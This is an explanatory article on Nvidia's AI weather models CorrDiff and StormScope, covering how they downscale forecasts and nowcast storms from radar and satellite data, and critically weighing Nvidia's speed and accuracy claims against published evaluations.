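Nvidia's version for the contiguous United States turns 25 km forecasts from NOAA's global ensemble into 3 km maps like those of HRRR, NOAA's regional physics model. According to Nvidia's model card, *corrdiff*, the inputs are 37 weather variables and the lead time, so the network can in principle allow for errors that grow during the forecast. The Taiwan model learned only from ERA5 and couldn't do this. The US version predicts temperature, wind, precipitation amount, and whether the precipitation falls as rain, snow, ice pellets or freezing rain. The card lists test data from January to July 2024 but gives no scores.

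The US grid has nearly 1.9 million points, more than nine times as many as Taiwan's. In Nvidia's *Gen AI Super-Resolution Accelerates Weather Prediction with Scalable, Low-Compute Models*, the U-Net processes the whole country at once, while the diffusion model works on overlapping patches that the software merges.

A newer version for Europe predicts 45 variables at about 6 km and no longer uses the split. *Efficient Analog-Initialized Latent Transport for Spatially Coherent Probabilistic Downscaling* (Miralles, 2026) describes it as a diffusion transformer that generates the fields directly. The trouble with direct generation in 2023 may therefore have come from the network or data used then, rather than from downscaling itself.

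Other groups have trained their own versions of CorrDiff. Nvidia reports that G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, uses one model at 2 km resolution for the whole country and another at 200 m for Abu Dhabi. Frastali, Paudel and colleagues (2026), in *Apeliotes*, trained a 4 km version for the eastern United States. It predicts wind at seven levels within a single layer of the coarse input, which helps in estimating wind turbine output.

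### "Up to 500x faster"

In its January announcement, Nvidia wrote that CorrDiff makes local forecasts "up to 500x faster than traditional methods", but didn't name the methods. The figure matches a comparison in an appendix to the Taiwan study. WRF took about 20 minutes to forecast 13 hours on 928 processor cores of a Fujitsu supercomputer, or 91 seconds per forecast hour. CorrDiff needed 0.18 seconds per map on one H100 GPU:

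$$\frac{91.38}{0.18} \approx 508$$

WRF calculates the full three-dimensional atmosphere in steps of a few seconds, whereas CorrDiff produces four maps for a single moment. The comparison excludes the global forecast that both need first, as well as the regional data assimilation that prepares WRF's starting conditions. Including data assimilation would multiply the agency's computing by 1.5 to 2. CorrDiff has no such step, so it can't use the latest local radar data. Elsewhere in the same paper, Mardani and colleagues give speed-ups of 22 and 652 times.

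They didn't count training either, which took about 21,500 GPU-hours. If every GPU drew its full 700 watts, training used about 15,000 kilowatt-hours, as much as WRF would use for about 3,200 13-hour forecasts. An agency making four forecasts a day would need more than two years to recover this energy if it replaced single WRF forecasts, but less than a month if it replaced ensembles of 32. Nvidia has since reduced training for most countries to around a hundred GPU-hours, so training energy matters less for newer versions.

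In *Faster Forecasts* in November 2024, Nvidia also claimed that the US version of CorrDiff was 500 times faster than a physics model, which is harder to support. Nvidia's own measurements show that the first release took 32 seconds per map on an H100, and the next one 10 seconds. For the first release to be 500 times faster, the physics model would have to take nearly four and a half hours to compute one hour of weather. For the later release, it would have to take 86 minutes. An agency couldn't forecast at either speed, because the model would run slower than the weather itself. Nvidia may have assumed far fewer processors than an agency uses, but it doesn't give the number. It later reported making the US version 22 times faster on an H100 than its original code, partly by reducing the diffusion steps to 12.

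The speedup of G42's system over WRF depends on how many processors WRF runs on. For one day of forecasts, G42's system needs 170 seconds of GPU time and WRF needs 960 core-hours. On 928 cores, as in Taiwan, WRF would finish in about an hour, so a single GPU would be about 22 times faster.

### Weather agencies and companies using it

The Israel Meteorological Service uses CorrDiff in a daily forecasting system called F3. According to Nvidia, the service trained CorrDiff to imitate its regional physics model, ICON, using ECMWF's coarser forecasts as input, and now issues 2.5 km forecasts four times a day. Users include the police, the fire service and the road authorities.

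Amir Givati, the service's director, says the system needs 90 per cent less compute time than a physics model run without AI on a CPU cluster. This tenfold reduction is far smaller than a factor of 500, but it is still a large saving for a small agency. Neither Givati nor Nvidia specifies the hardware or the number of ensemble members, or says whether the figure includes training.

Givati also says that F3 was the best of the service's models at predicting six hours of rain in a recent storm, apparently the one in early January 2026 that brought 150 mm in that time. The result shows that the system can produce a useful forecast of dangerous rain, but one storm can't establish which model is best. Among five equally good models, each has a one-in-five chance of coming first in a single comparison. F3 also learned from ICON, so it has no obvious reason to be consistently more accurate than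 ICON, although the average of an ensemble can beat a single ICON forecast. Scores for a whole rainy season would show which model is best, but the service has not published any. Nvidia adds that F3 saved 20 to 30 per cent of Tel Aviv's budget for preparing for hazards such as floods, but does not explain the calculation.

MeteoSwiss has compared CorrDiff with its operational ensemble more systematically. In *Generative Diffusion Downscaling for the Alps*, Leutwyler, Stamenkovic and colleagues (2026) found CorrDiff competitive, but only after "substantial targeted adaptations". The adapted model reproduced the daily cycle of rain and the frequency of heavy rain.

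Taiwan's weather agency supplied the data for the original model, and the National Science and Technology Center for Disaster Reduction shows CorrDiff's predictions on its monitoring site. Nvidia estimates the energy saved at a gigawatt-hour. According to the Taiwan study's figures, WRF would use that much energy to run a 1,000-member, 24-hour forecast every day for nearly four months. The centre is unlikely to have run such a large ensemble with WRF, so much of the saving may be hypothetical.

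The Italian energy company Eni is testing FourCastNet and CorrDiff for forecasts of weather and gas demand several weeks ahead. Nobody can predict individual showers at that range, so the local detail can only show what is typical under the predicted large-scale weather. S&P Global Energy is working with Nvidia on long-term climate projections. Nvidia says that in this work CorrDiff learns to convert the output of climate models into maps that resemble ERA5, while also correcting the models' biases. Neither Eni nor S&P Global Energy has published results showing how much CorrDiff improves its estimates.

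### Errors in the coarse forecast

CorrDiff can sharpen a storm, but it can do little to move one that the global model has put in the wrong place. In *China Regional 3km Downscaling Based on Residual Corrective Diffusion Model*, Sun, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested CorrDiff on forecasts up to three days ahead from one physics-based and one AI global model. Most of the team worked at China's weather agency, and one member was from Nvidia. For most variables, the downscaled forecasts had smaller average errors than the agency's own 3 km physics model. The errors were smallest when the input was ERA5, which contains no forecast error.

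The comparison covers only seven start times, three of them chosen because of typhoons. It also uses average error, which favours smooth maps because a sharp storm in the wrong place counts as an error both where it was forecast and where it actually was. The U-Net alone always had a smaller error than a single CorrDiff sample. In one forecast of Typhoon Khanun, the wind error was 5.24 m/s for the regional physics model and 2.18 m/s for the U-Net applied to the AI global forecast. The U-Net's storm was much too smooth, but its centre was closer to the right position.

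Because CorrDiff's spread is often too small, users may not notice that a forecast is doubtful. In *Climate downscaling with likelihood functional flow matching* (2026), a rebuilt CorrDiff had a spread of only 40 per cent of its error for daily mean temperature. The paper's rival model reached 55 per cent, so the problem isn't unique to CorrDiff. The spread is still somewhat informative, as Sun and colleagues found that errors were much smaller where the CorrDiff members agreed, though they examined only one date.

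CorrDiff also treats every hour separately, so nothing ensures that a rain band moves smoothly from one map to the next. The original software uses the same random noise for every hour of an ensemble member. This links the maps, but *EnScale* (2025) notes that it limits how much the members differ.

### New regions and a changing climate

A country that wants its own CorrDiff needs an archive of detailed maps to train it on. Taiwan's archive covered three years and MeteoSwiss's covered 20. Such archives usually come from the expensive regional models that CorrDiff is meant to replace, and many poorer countries don't have an archive.

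Using a model trained on another archive reduces accuracy. Miralles tested Nvidia's European version against the Norwegian weather service's analyses of the Nordic region, which were not in its training data. Miralles's own model, trained on those analyses, cut the errors in temperature and both wind components by 12 to 16 per cent. A small CorrDiff trained on the same Nordic data did better than Miralles's model on temperature and wind. The two comparisons used different scores, but they suggest that the training data were a bigger problem than the method. Miralles's model also takes little computing to train, at about 12 hours on one H200 GPU.

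S&P's projections face the same difficulty in a warmer climate, because CorrDiff learns the link between coarse and fine weather from past data. That link may not hold for heavier rain or hotter days than any in the archive, and there are no observations of the future to test it on. *Dynamical generative downscaling of climate model ensembles* proposes a compromise in which a regional physics model first refines the projection to an intermediate grid and a diffusion model then adds the finest detail. This takes more computing than CorrDiff alone, but the physics model can respond to conditions missing from the training data.

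## How StormScope predicts storms from radar and satellite images

CorrDiff puts showers in plausible places, but forecasters issuing warnings for the next hour or two need to know what existing storms will do. Weather agencies predict this with detailed physics models or by extrapolating the movement of rain seen on radar. StormScope instead learns to predict storms from radar and satellite images.

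### Why storms are hard for physics models

HRRR, NOAA's 3 km regional model, works in time steps of seconds and starts a new forecast every hour. Its grid is fine enough to simulate the rising air in a large thunderstorm, but the model still needs approximate rules for rain, hail and ice. There are several sets of these rules, and the choice between them strongly affects how a simulated storm develops. For example, if rain evaporates too quickly in the model, it cools the air below too much. That cold air spreads along the ground and can set off new storms or cut an old one off from its supply of warm air.

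The starting conditions may be an even bigger problem, as Pathak, Abbas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Accurate Storm-Scale Evolution from Observations*, the January version of the StormScope paper. Storms need warm, moist air, but direct measurements of temperature, humidity and wind are rarely close enough together to describe a single storm. Radar detects rain, and the model has to infer the state of the air that produced it. Geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, give only a rough indication of temperature and humidity at different heights, and only under clear skies.

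Even a good estimate of the current weather never fits a forecast model's equations exactly, so the simulated atmosphere starts with a shock that sends out false waves. In a global model, these waves die away long before the forecast stops being useful. But thunderstorms change about as quickly as the shock fades, which makes the two hard to separate. Agencies therefore filter the starting state of a storm model more heavily. This can remove real detail, so NOAA publishes its best estimate of the current weather separately from its forecasts. Once the forecast starts, the simulated storms still need tens of minutes to develop.

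### What extrapolation misses

Extrapolation avoids these problems because it doesn't simulate the atmosphere. A program compares the last few radar images, works out how each area of rain is moving, and keeps it moving in the same way. If $R(x,t)$ is the strength of the radar echo at place $x$ and time $t$, and $v$ is the velocity, the forecast for a time $\tau$ later is

$$R(x, t+\tau) = R(x - v\tau,\; t)$$

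Simple extrapolation assumes that a storm keeps its current speed, direction and intensity. It predicts that a shower travelling east at 60 km/h will be 30 km further east in half an hour and just as heavy. This takes little computation, and the forecast is useful for about an hour before its accuracy drops quickly.

The formula can move rain but can't create it, so if there is no echo upwind, the forecast stays dry even when a storm is about to form. Existing storms can't strengthen or die out in the forecast either. *Skillful Nowcasting of Convective Clouds With a Cascade Diffusion Model* (2025) traces this weakness to the assumption that brightness stays constant from one image to the next. Some programs add random noise to represent growth and decay, but they often smooth out the small details of storms.

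A forecast for Kansas on 14 March 2024 shows how StormScope differs from extrapolation, which can only move the radar echoes present at the start. Two storms strengthened in the first hour, and a third became distinct in the second. The January version of StormScope predicted all three, although the details matched the radar less well after two hours.

Satellite images can give earlier warning of a new storm than radar, because a growing cloud becomes taller, and its top colder, before it contains enough rain to produce a strong radar echo. Pathak and colleagues hypothesize that this satellite information helps StormScope predict where storms will begin and end.

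### What StormScope receives

The revised paper, *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations*, describes a system that covers the contiguous United States on HRRR's 3 km grid, with about 1.8 million points. Its input is the past hour of observations: eight satellite channels, lightning counts and two radar products.

The satellite channels come from GOES-East, an American geostationary satellite. Three measure reflected sunlight, which shows cloud texture by day and nothing at night. One measures shortwave infrared radiation. Three more are sensitive to water vapour in the upper, middle and lower atmosphere. The last, at a wavelength of 10.35 micrometres, shows the temperature of cloud tops, which are coldest in tall storms. In the January design, the network also receives the angle of the sun, so it can distinguish nightfall from clearing skies.

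The radar data come from a NOAA system that merges the images of many radars. In the January design, the only radar input is composite reflectivity, the strongest echo at any height above each point. Meteorologists measure it in dBZ, a logarithmic scale. To convert reflectivity into rainfall, Pathak and colleagues use

$$10^{\,\mathrm{dBZ}/10} = 300\,R^{1.4}$$

where $R$ is now the rain rate in millimetres per hour. An echo of 20 dBZ corresponds to about half a millimetre per hour, and one of 40 dBZ to about 12.

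The radar and satellite images don't line up exactly. GOES-East views the United States at an angle from the south-east, so the top of a tall cloud appears too far to the north-west. For a cloud 12 km high over Kansas, the shift is about 15 km, or five grid boxes. StormScope is given the latitude and longitude of each point and could learn to correct for some of this shift, but Pathak and colleagues list it as a problem they still have to investigate.

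### One ten-minute step

StormScope has a satellite branch and a radar branch. Each predicts what its instruments will observe ten minutes from now. The software adds the predictions to the input, drops the oldest images, and runs both branches again. Twelve rounds make a two-hour forecast. As with Atlas, the system soon works entirely from its own output, and errors build up. *Skillful Nowcasting of Convective Clouds With a Cascade Diffusion Model* cites this buildup of errors as the reason forecasts from satellite or radar images rarely extend beyond six hours.

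In the January design, the radar branch receives both satellite and radar images, but the satellite branch never receives radar. In a worked example from Nvidia's documentation, *StormScope Satellite and Radar Nowcasting*, the radar branch gets a real satellite image for the first step and the satellite branch's predicted images after that. Pathak and colleagues consider it critical to keep radar out of the satellite branch, because this allows the branch to run where there is no radar. However, radar can't correct the satellite forecast, even when it detects a storm hidden beneath high cloud.

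Both branches use diffusion transformers, the type of network that Kossaifi and colleagues adapted for Atlas. The January version divides its 6 km grid into 28,672 patches of four by four points. StormScope uses local attention, which compares each patch only with those in a window of 31 by 31 patches. Each layer therefore compares about 28 million pairs of patches, instead of the roughly 820 million that global attention would require. As in Atlas's decoder, information spreads further with each of the 16 layers.

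The revised version has an attention window of 49 by 49 patches. If the patches are still four points wide, each covers 12 km, and the window extends 288 km in every direction. Weather from outside it would have to travel at more than 1,700 km/h to arrive within ten minutes, so restricting attention to the window should have little effect on a single step. Global attention made long forecasts more stable for Atlas, but Atlas takes sixty steps, while a two-hour StormScope forecast takes twelve.

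Local attention also makes it easier to split training between GPUs. Training on the 3 km map needs more memory than one 80 GB GPU has, so the researchers gave the northern half to one GPU and the southern half to another. Only patches near the dividing line need data from the other side. In a test with the satellite network, the GPUs trained 87.5 per cent as fast this way as when each handled whole maps. Pathak and colleagues avoided the overlapping patches used in the US CorrDiff because such patches limit how much of the surrounding area the network can use and can make the merged map less coherent.

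### How it learns to draw a storm

Like GenCast, StormScope uses diffusion to avoid blurred forecasts. The network $D$ learns to recover the real next image $x$ from a copy with random noise $n_\sigma$ of strength $\sigma$, by minimizing

$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\lambda(\sigma)\,\big|D(x+n_\sigma;\; x_{\text{past}},\, c,\, \sigma) - x\big|^2\Big]$$

Here $x_{\text{past}}$ stands for the earlier images and $c$ for other information, such as the angle of the sun. The factor $\lambda(\sigma)$ sets the weight given to each noise level.

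The network's task depends on the amount of noise. Suppose the past images make a 40 dBZ storm and no echo (0 dBZ) equally likely at one point, and the noisy value there is 38. If the noise has a standard deviation of 100, that value provides almost no information, and the answer with the lowest expected error is about 21, roughly halfway between 0 and 40. If the standard deviation is 5, a storm is almost certain, and the best answer is 40. So the network has to work out the broad pattern when the noise is strong, and it fills in the storms' edges and small cells when the noise is weak and the storms' positions are already clear.

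Pathak and colleagues train separate networks, which they call experts, for different noise levels to improve both the large-scale structure and the fine detail. The January version has two experts for each model, and the revised version has three. A forecast starts with the expert for strong noise and switches to the next one as the image becomes clearer. The experts need more training and storage than a single network, but they don't add to the running time because only one runs at a time.

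In a StormScope forecast for the central United States on 15 May 2024, scattered storms merged into a single large system within six hours in one of three ensemble members, as they did in reality. In the other two, they stayed apart. Whether storms merge depends heavily on chance, so a good ensemble should include both outcomes, but three members are too few to tell whether StormScope gives them the right probabilities.

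### Training and running time

The January networks have 195 million parameters each. Pathak and colleagues trained them on satellite images from 2018 to 2023 and radar images from 2020 to 2023, and kept 2024 for testing. Training one model took about 48 hours on 32 H100s, or about 1,500 GPU-hours, compared with 90,000 for FourCastNet 3. Six years of satellite images at ten-minute intervals come to about 315,000 images, more than five times the number of ERA5 maps used for Atlas. Successive images are very similar, but each one can show many storms in different places, and a network with local attention can learn from each storm.

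The revised networks are larger, at 261 million parameters each. A two-hour forecast for the whole country takes about 5.5 minutes on two B300s, a newer generation of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. The January version takes 33 seconds per ten-minute step on one H100, or nearly seven minutes for two hours, but this covers only one of the two branches, and its 6 km grid has a quarter as many points as the revised version's. Much of the time goes into the 100 small denoising steps it uses to make each image. Pathak and colleagues expect to speed this up, for example by training a network to do the same work in fewer steps.

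New satellite and radar data arrive every two to four minutes, so an agency with enough GPUs could start a new forecast every few minutes, compared with every hour for HRRR. A large ensemble would need many more GPUs. With the January version, one member takes about 13 minutes if both branches run on the same H100, so 24 members on that chip would take more than five hours and finish well after the forecast period had ended.

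The January version of StormScope was trained on data from the GOES-16 satellite, which GOES-19 replaced in April 2025. GOES-19 carries the same type of camera, so the change should be fairly easy for StormScope. A camera with different channels would probably require retraining.

### What Nvidia released in January

The revised paper describes a different system from the one Nvidia released on 26 January 2026. The January paper describes two kinds of model, both on a 6 km grid. One forecasts up to two hours ahead in ten-minute steps, using only observations. The other forecasts up to 12 hours ahead in one-hour steps and also needs forecasts from NOAA's global physics model, GFS.

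The hourly satellite model takes Z500 from GFS, a physics-based global forecast. Z500 shows the large-scale winds that steer storms. The hourly radar model takes GFS's coarse forecast of radar echoes. The models need these inputs because, over many hours, the steering winds change and weather arrives from outside the region, and local images contain little information about either. The researchers limited each model to one GFS variable to reduce the effect of GFS errors. They suggest that an AI global model could supply the same information.

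Nvidia advertised Earth-2 Nowcasting as predicting storms up to six hours ahead. The observation-only models in the January paper were meant for forecasts up to two hours ahead, so a six-hour forecast with that release requires the hourly version, which relies partly on GFS, a physics model. The hourly version is the default in Nvidia's software, so anyone who follows the worked example without changing the settings gets a forecast that depends partly on GFS.

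Nvidia's documentation from early 2026 lists the public models:

| Branch | Grid | Time step | Past images used | Needs GFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 6 km | 60 minutes | 1 | Yes |
| Satellite | 6 km | 10 minutes | 6, or 1 in a second version | No |
| Satellite | 3 km | 10 minutes | 1 | No |
| Radar | 6 km | 60 minutes | 1 | Through the satellite forecast |
| Radar | 6 km | 10 minutes | 6 | No |

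*StormScopeGOES* lists the 3 km satellite model, but *earth2studio.models.px.StormScopeMRMS*, the page for the radar models, lists none finer than 6 km. The public radar models predict only composite reflectivity, and no model in the table predicts lightning, so the table doesn't include the full 3 km system with lightning. These pages are older than the revised paper, which cites websites accessed in late August. Nvidia's 31 August model card mentions a StormScope release for satellite and radar, but doesn't specify whether it contains the revised networks.

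The hourly radar model in the table also differs from the one in the January paper. The paper's version uses the coarse GFS forecast of radar echoes, while the public version uses only radar and satellite images. According to Pathak and colleagues, leaving out the GFS echoes makes the forecast less accurate, especially at longer lead times.

### Europe, the Middle East and Africa

The version for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, released in July 2026, predicts only satellite images. It uses 16 channels from the newest generation of Meteosat satellites, twice as many as the American version. It predicts the next image, ten minutes ahead, from six past images. The grid spacing is 2 km directly below the satellite and widens towards the edges of its view.

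One of the two networks covers Europe, with 306 million parameters and 2.7 million points. The other covers the whole region with 19 million points, about ten times as many as the 3 km American grid. It has only 176 million parameters, presumably to keep the computation manageable. Both networks also receive the height of the ground, the share of land and water in each grid box, and the angle from which the satellite sees it. The viewing angle should help the networks account for the apparent displacement of tall clouds, which is large in northern Europe.

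According to Nvidia's model card, the training data run from November 2024 to May 2026, because the satellite is so new. These 19 months include only one summer, the main thunderstorm season in most of Europe, so the network may have seen few examples of the most severe storms. The test data cover only October 2024, which reveals little about how well the network predicts such storms in summer, and the card gives no scores.

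### Hail in Colorado

Researchers at Colorado State University have trained a version of StormScope for hail, which Meteorological Technology International calls Hail-StormScope. It covers northern Colorado and southern Wyoming. The team trained it on images from NEXRAD, the national network of weather radars, and data from its own radar, CHIVO. Training and installing the model took a few months, and it makes forecasts in minutes on H100 and A100 GPUs.

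The team had previously forecast storms by extrapolation. In *Colorado State University Develops Real-Time Hailstorm Forecasting Model Using StormScope*, Nvidia writes that earlier methods worked for 30 to 60 minutes, while the new model gives skilful ensemble forecasts two to three hours ahead. It publishes no scores, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The project does show that a university can adapt the design to one region and one hazard without Nvidia's national dataset. Nvidia also says the model is ready for other radar networks in the United States, Europe and Asia. It would need testing there, even if the networks' images are easy to combine, because hailstorms elsewhere can develop differently from those beside the Rocky Mountains.

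### Places without weather radar

Many countries have few weather radars or none, and no radar network covers the open ocean. Countries in Meteosat's coverage area can now run a satellite-only version of StormScope. It predicts where clouds are likely to move, which ones are likely to grow, and how cold their tops will become. Users can run an ensemble to get several possible outcomes. Forecasters can use these predictions to identify dangerous storms, much as they already use real satellite images.

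It doesn't show how much rain will reach the ground or whether there will be hail. The American radar branch can't provide this information, because it needs a real radar image to start from and was trained only on storms in the United States.

Results from another model, LightningCast, suggest that adding radar to satellite images improves forecasts. LightningCast was developed by NOAA and CIMSS, a satellite research institute in Wisconsin, and predicts the chance of lightning in the next hour. The first version uses satellite images alone, and NOAA found it good enough to begin moving it into regular service. The second also uses radar echoes from the height where the temperature is −10 °C, which indicate how much ice a storm contains. CIMSS reports in *LightningCast v1 vs v2* that this improved short-term predictions across the contiguous United States. One example is a day when dense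 middle and high cloud covered the Dallas area. Satellite images show little of what is happening beneath such cloud.

A country without radar could train a substitute for the radar branch. Pathak and colleagues suggest using whatever local observations are available, which might come from rain gauges or lightning sensors. The new Meteosat satellites also carry a lightning detector, but Nvidia's July model doesn't use it.

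StormScope-Solar, which Nvidia released for the United States in August 2026, shows how such an addition could work. It uses two small networks, with about 3 million parameters each, to estimate from a satellite image how much sunlight reaches the ground. If the image is a StormScope prediction, the result is a forecast for solar power. In a test at 14 ground stations, the average error was 41 per cent lower than that of HRRR's analysis. The test used real images, so it measured only the conversion into sunlight, not the accuracy of a forecast. Rain would be harder to estimate this way because satellite images show the clouds that block the sun but little of the rain beneath them.

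## How StormScope compares with other storm forecasts

At the launch, Nvidia called StormScope the first model to outperform physics-based models on short-term precipitation "by simulating storm dynamics directly". Mike Pritchard made the same claim at the briefing beforehand, according to Fierce Sensors. Pathak and colleagues were more cautious in the abstract of the scientific paper published that week, describing the forecasts as "competitive with" the best regional physics models for up to six hours.

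### The evidence in January

Pathak and colleagues compared StormScope with HRRR, NOAA's 3 km regional model, on 360 start times spread over 2024. They used the fractions skill score, which allows for small errors in position. Around every point on the map, the score compares the share of the surrounding area where the forecast has an echo above some threshold, $f$, with the share where the radar has one, $o$:

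$$\mathrm{FSS} = 1 - \frac{\sum (f-o)^2}{\sum f^2 + \sum o^2}$$

A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast whose echoes are nowhere near the real ones scores 0. A shower forecast in the wrong grid box lowers the score only slightly if it is in the right neighbourhood.

Single StormScope forecasts clearly beat single HRRR forecasts for the first three hours and remained competitive until about the fifth. This held for echoes above 20 dBZ, scored over areas 18 km wide, and above 30 dBZ, scored over areas 42 km wide. StormScope also scored better on cold cloud tops in the first three hours. At the 30 dBZ threshold, the difference between the models was statistically significant at every lead time except four hours, probably because the models were about level then and HRRR was ahead afterward.

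These results come from the hourly version of StormScope, so they show that AI with a little help from a physics model can beat another physics model. The thresholds are also low for a storm model. 30 dBZ corresponds to about 2.4 mm of rain per hour by the formula Pathak and colleagues use.

StormScope also had the lower CRPS, but the HRRR ensemble it was compared with was weak. HRRR makes one forecast at a time, so the researchers assembled a five-member ensemble from its latest forecast and the previous four. For a forecast one hour ahead, the oldest member was already five hours old. Pathak and colleagues recommended testing StormScope against a real physics-based ensemble next.

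StormScope was the first to beat HRRR with single forecasts learned mainly from observations. Nvidia's own StormCast had already surpassed HRRR in 2024, and NOAA's HRRRCast did so in 2025, but both needed to average several ensemble members. Both had also learned from HRRR's output and start from its analysis. A Google system combines satellite, radar and physics-model data to predict the probability of rain at each place, but it doesn't forecast moving storms. When StormCast came out, Axios' *New Nvidia model could bolster severe weather forecasts* (2024) reported that Nvidia's researchers were among those who thought the older methods should not be discarded.

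Pathak and colleagues separately tested the observation-only version against pySTEPS, an open program that extrapolates the movement of rain. They chose 250 start times with heavy precipitation in the winter and spring of 2024, and scored echoes above 40 dBZ. Both methods did poorly at the scale of a single 6 km grid box. Over larger areas, StormScope was noticeably better from about 20 minutes onwards. It also found more of the individual storms, although its share of false alarms was not always lower. pySTEPS can work at 1 or 2 km, but the researchers ran it on StormScope's 6 km grid, so they may have underestimated it. They did not compare StormScope with the best AI models for radar nowcasting, or claim that it surpassed them.

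### Hits, misses and false alarms

The revised paper reports a much harder test, and its main scores come from counting. Where the forecast has a strong echo and the radar does too, the forecast scores a hit. A real echo that the forecast lacks is a miss, and a predicted echo that never appears is a false alarm. Meteorologists derive three measures from the counts:

$$\mathrm{POD} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}}, \qquad \mathrm{SR} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{false alarms}}, \qquad \mathrm{CSI} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}+\text{false alarms}}$$

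The probability of detection (POD) is the share of real echoes that were forecast. The success ratio (SR) is the share of forecast echoes that were real. Either is easy to raise by letting the other fall. For example, a forecast of storms everywhere would have a perfect POD but a low SR. The critical success index (CSI) penalizes both missed echoes and false alarms. None of the three counts correct predictions of no storm. This is sensible because most of the map is dry most of the time, so a forecast of no storms would be right nearly everywhere.

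Exact matching would be too strict on a 3 km grid. A storm predicted one box too far east would count as a miss in one box and a false alarm in the other, although the error would hardly matter to someone issuing a warning for a county. Pathak and colleagues therefore count a point as stormy if there is an echo above the threshold anywhere in the surrounding square, which is 33 km, or 11 grid boxes, wide. They apply this rule to both the forecast and the radar image.

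Suppose the radar shows one small storm and the forecast puts it 12 km too far east. Each storm now fills a square 11 boxes wide, and the squares are four boxes apart, so they share seven of the 15 columns they cover together. The CSI is 7/15, or 0.47, whereas exact matching would give zero. With an error of 33 km, the squares no longer overlap, and the CSI is zero under the neighbourhood rule too. Because a wider neighbourhood raises every forecast's score, CSIs from tests that use different widths can't be compared.

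### 929 forecasts against the Warn-on-Forecast System

The revised paper compares StormScope with the Warn-on-Forecast System (WoFS), a physics-based ensemble with a 3 km grid. NOAA's National Severe Storms Laboratory (NSSL) developed WoFS, and several of the laboratory's researchers co-wrote the paper. Forecasters normally issue a tornado or hail warning once radar or a spotter has detected a dangerous storm. WoFS is designed to let them warn earlier, based on a forecast. According to the University of Oklahoma, it predicts which storms will become severe, potentially hours ahead. The university gives the example of a tornado in Carter County, Missouri, that left a 50-mile path of destruction. NSSL's *2025 in a Flash* (2026) says the system can give up to two hours' notice of tornadoes. The National Weather Service took it over in 2025 for demonstration, a step short of full operational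 use.

WoFS is a better benchmark than HRRR because it is a true ensemble built for severe weather. Pathak and colleagues compared it with StormScope on 929 forecasts from the 2025 severe-weather season, after correcting WoFS for its systematic bias. StormScope ran on its 3 km grid.

Thirty minutes ahead, at a threshold of 40 dBZ, StormScope had a probability of detection of 75 per cent and a success ratio of 75 per cent. For every 100 stormy points on the radar map, it therefore had 75 hits, 25 misses and 25 false alarms:

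$$\mathrm{CSI} = \frac{75}{75+25+25} = 0.60$$

WoFS detected 47 per cent, with a success ratio of 55 per cent. That makes 47 hits, 53 misses and about 38 false alarms:

$$\mathrm{CSI} = \frac{47}{47+53+38} = 0.34$$

Dividing 0.60 by 0.34 gives 1.76, hence the 76 per cent improvement the researchers report. The table shows how the gap changes with lead time. For the rows on whole storms, a program identifies each forecast storm as an object and pairs it with an observed one. The last two pairs of rows use the fractions skill score with probabilities from the full ensembles. The CSI at grid points uses only one member of each ensemble.

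| Measure | System | 30 min | 60 min | 120 min | 180 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI, 40 dBZ | StormScope | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| | WoFS | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| CSI, 55 dBZ | StormScope | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| | WoFS | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| CSI, whole storms | StormScope | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| | WoFS | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Fractions skill score, 40 dBZ | StormScope | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
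| | WoFS | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Fractions skill score, 55 dBZ | StormScope | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| | WoFS | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

At 40 dBZ, StormScope's CSI two hours ahead is about the same as WoFS's half an hour ahead. That comparison is probably more useful to a forecaster than the figure of 76 per cent, which is close to StormScope's largest CSI advantage at this threshold. The advantage is 71 per cent after one hour, 46 per cent after two and 17 per cent after three.

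Comparing single members also slightly favours StormScope, because WoFS is designed to produce probabilities from all its members together. With the full ensembles, StormScope's score at 30 minutes is still 44 per cent higher than that of WoFS.

The test's 929 forecasts outnumber the days in a year, so many of them must share the same weather, and the test has fewer than 929 independent cases. This can't explain the gap in the first hour, but it is a reason not to read much into the small differences at three hours, where each system leads on some measures.

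### The strongest echoes

An echo of 55 dBZ usually means torrential rain or hail. StormScope's CSI for such echoes is three times that of WoFS at 30 minutes and about double at an hour. Both systems still predict them poorly. Even at 30 minutes, StormScope catches only 44 per cent of the stormy area, and 57 per cent of what it predicts is a false alarm.

By three hours, WoFS is ahead. The reason becomes clear from the frequency bias, which compares how much stormy area a system predicts with how much there really is:

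$$\frac{\text{hits}+\text{false alarms}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}} = \frac{\mathrm{POD}}{\mathrm{SR}}$$

At 30 minutes, StormScope's figures of 0.44 and 0.43 give a ratio of about 1, so it predicts about the right amount. The ratio falls to 0.8 at one hour, 0.45 at two hours, and about 0.3 (0.04 divided by 0.13) at three hours, when WoFS still has a ratio of 0.9. StormScope's forecasts lose the most intense storms over time, so a forecaster who looked only at its three-hour map would conclude that the afternoon's worst storms were going to weaken.

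The weakening of the storm cores is surprising in a diffusion model, which is supposed to preserve extremes. The storms themselves survive, as the ratio at 40 dBZ is still nearly 0.9 after three hours. One possible cause is that errors build up over 18 ten-minute steps. Cores of 55 dBZ are also rare, so the network has few examples of how they last.

### New storms

The scores in the table combine two tasks, following existing storms and predicting ones that have not formed yet. StormScope has an advantage with existing storms because it starts from the radar image, so every storm begins in the right place and at the right strength. WoFS, like other physics models, has to develop its own storms first, and some of them end up in slightly different places from the real ones.

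The whole-storm scores fit this explanation. Between 30 minutes and three hours, WoFS's score falls from 0.35 to 0.24, while StormScope's falls from 0.68 to 0.22. Thunderstorm cells are short-lived, so many of those on the three-hour map did not exist at the start, and knowing the exact position of the old ones helps much less by then. The near-equal scores at three hours suggest that StormScope's early lead owes a lot to its accurate starting point.

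If so, simple extrapolation, which starts from the same radar image, might also beat WoFS at 30 minutes. StormScope did better than extrapolation in the January test, possibly because the satellite images help it with new storms. Scoring new storms separately and comparing StormScope with a version that has no satellite input would test this.

### Are the probabilities right?

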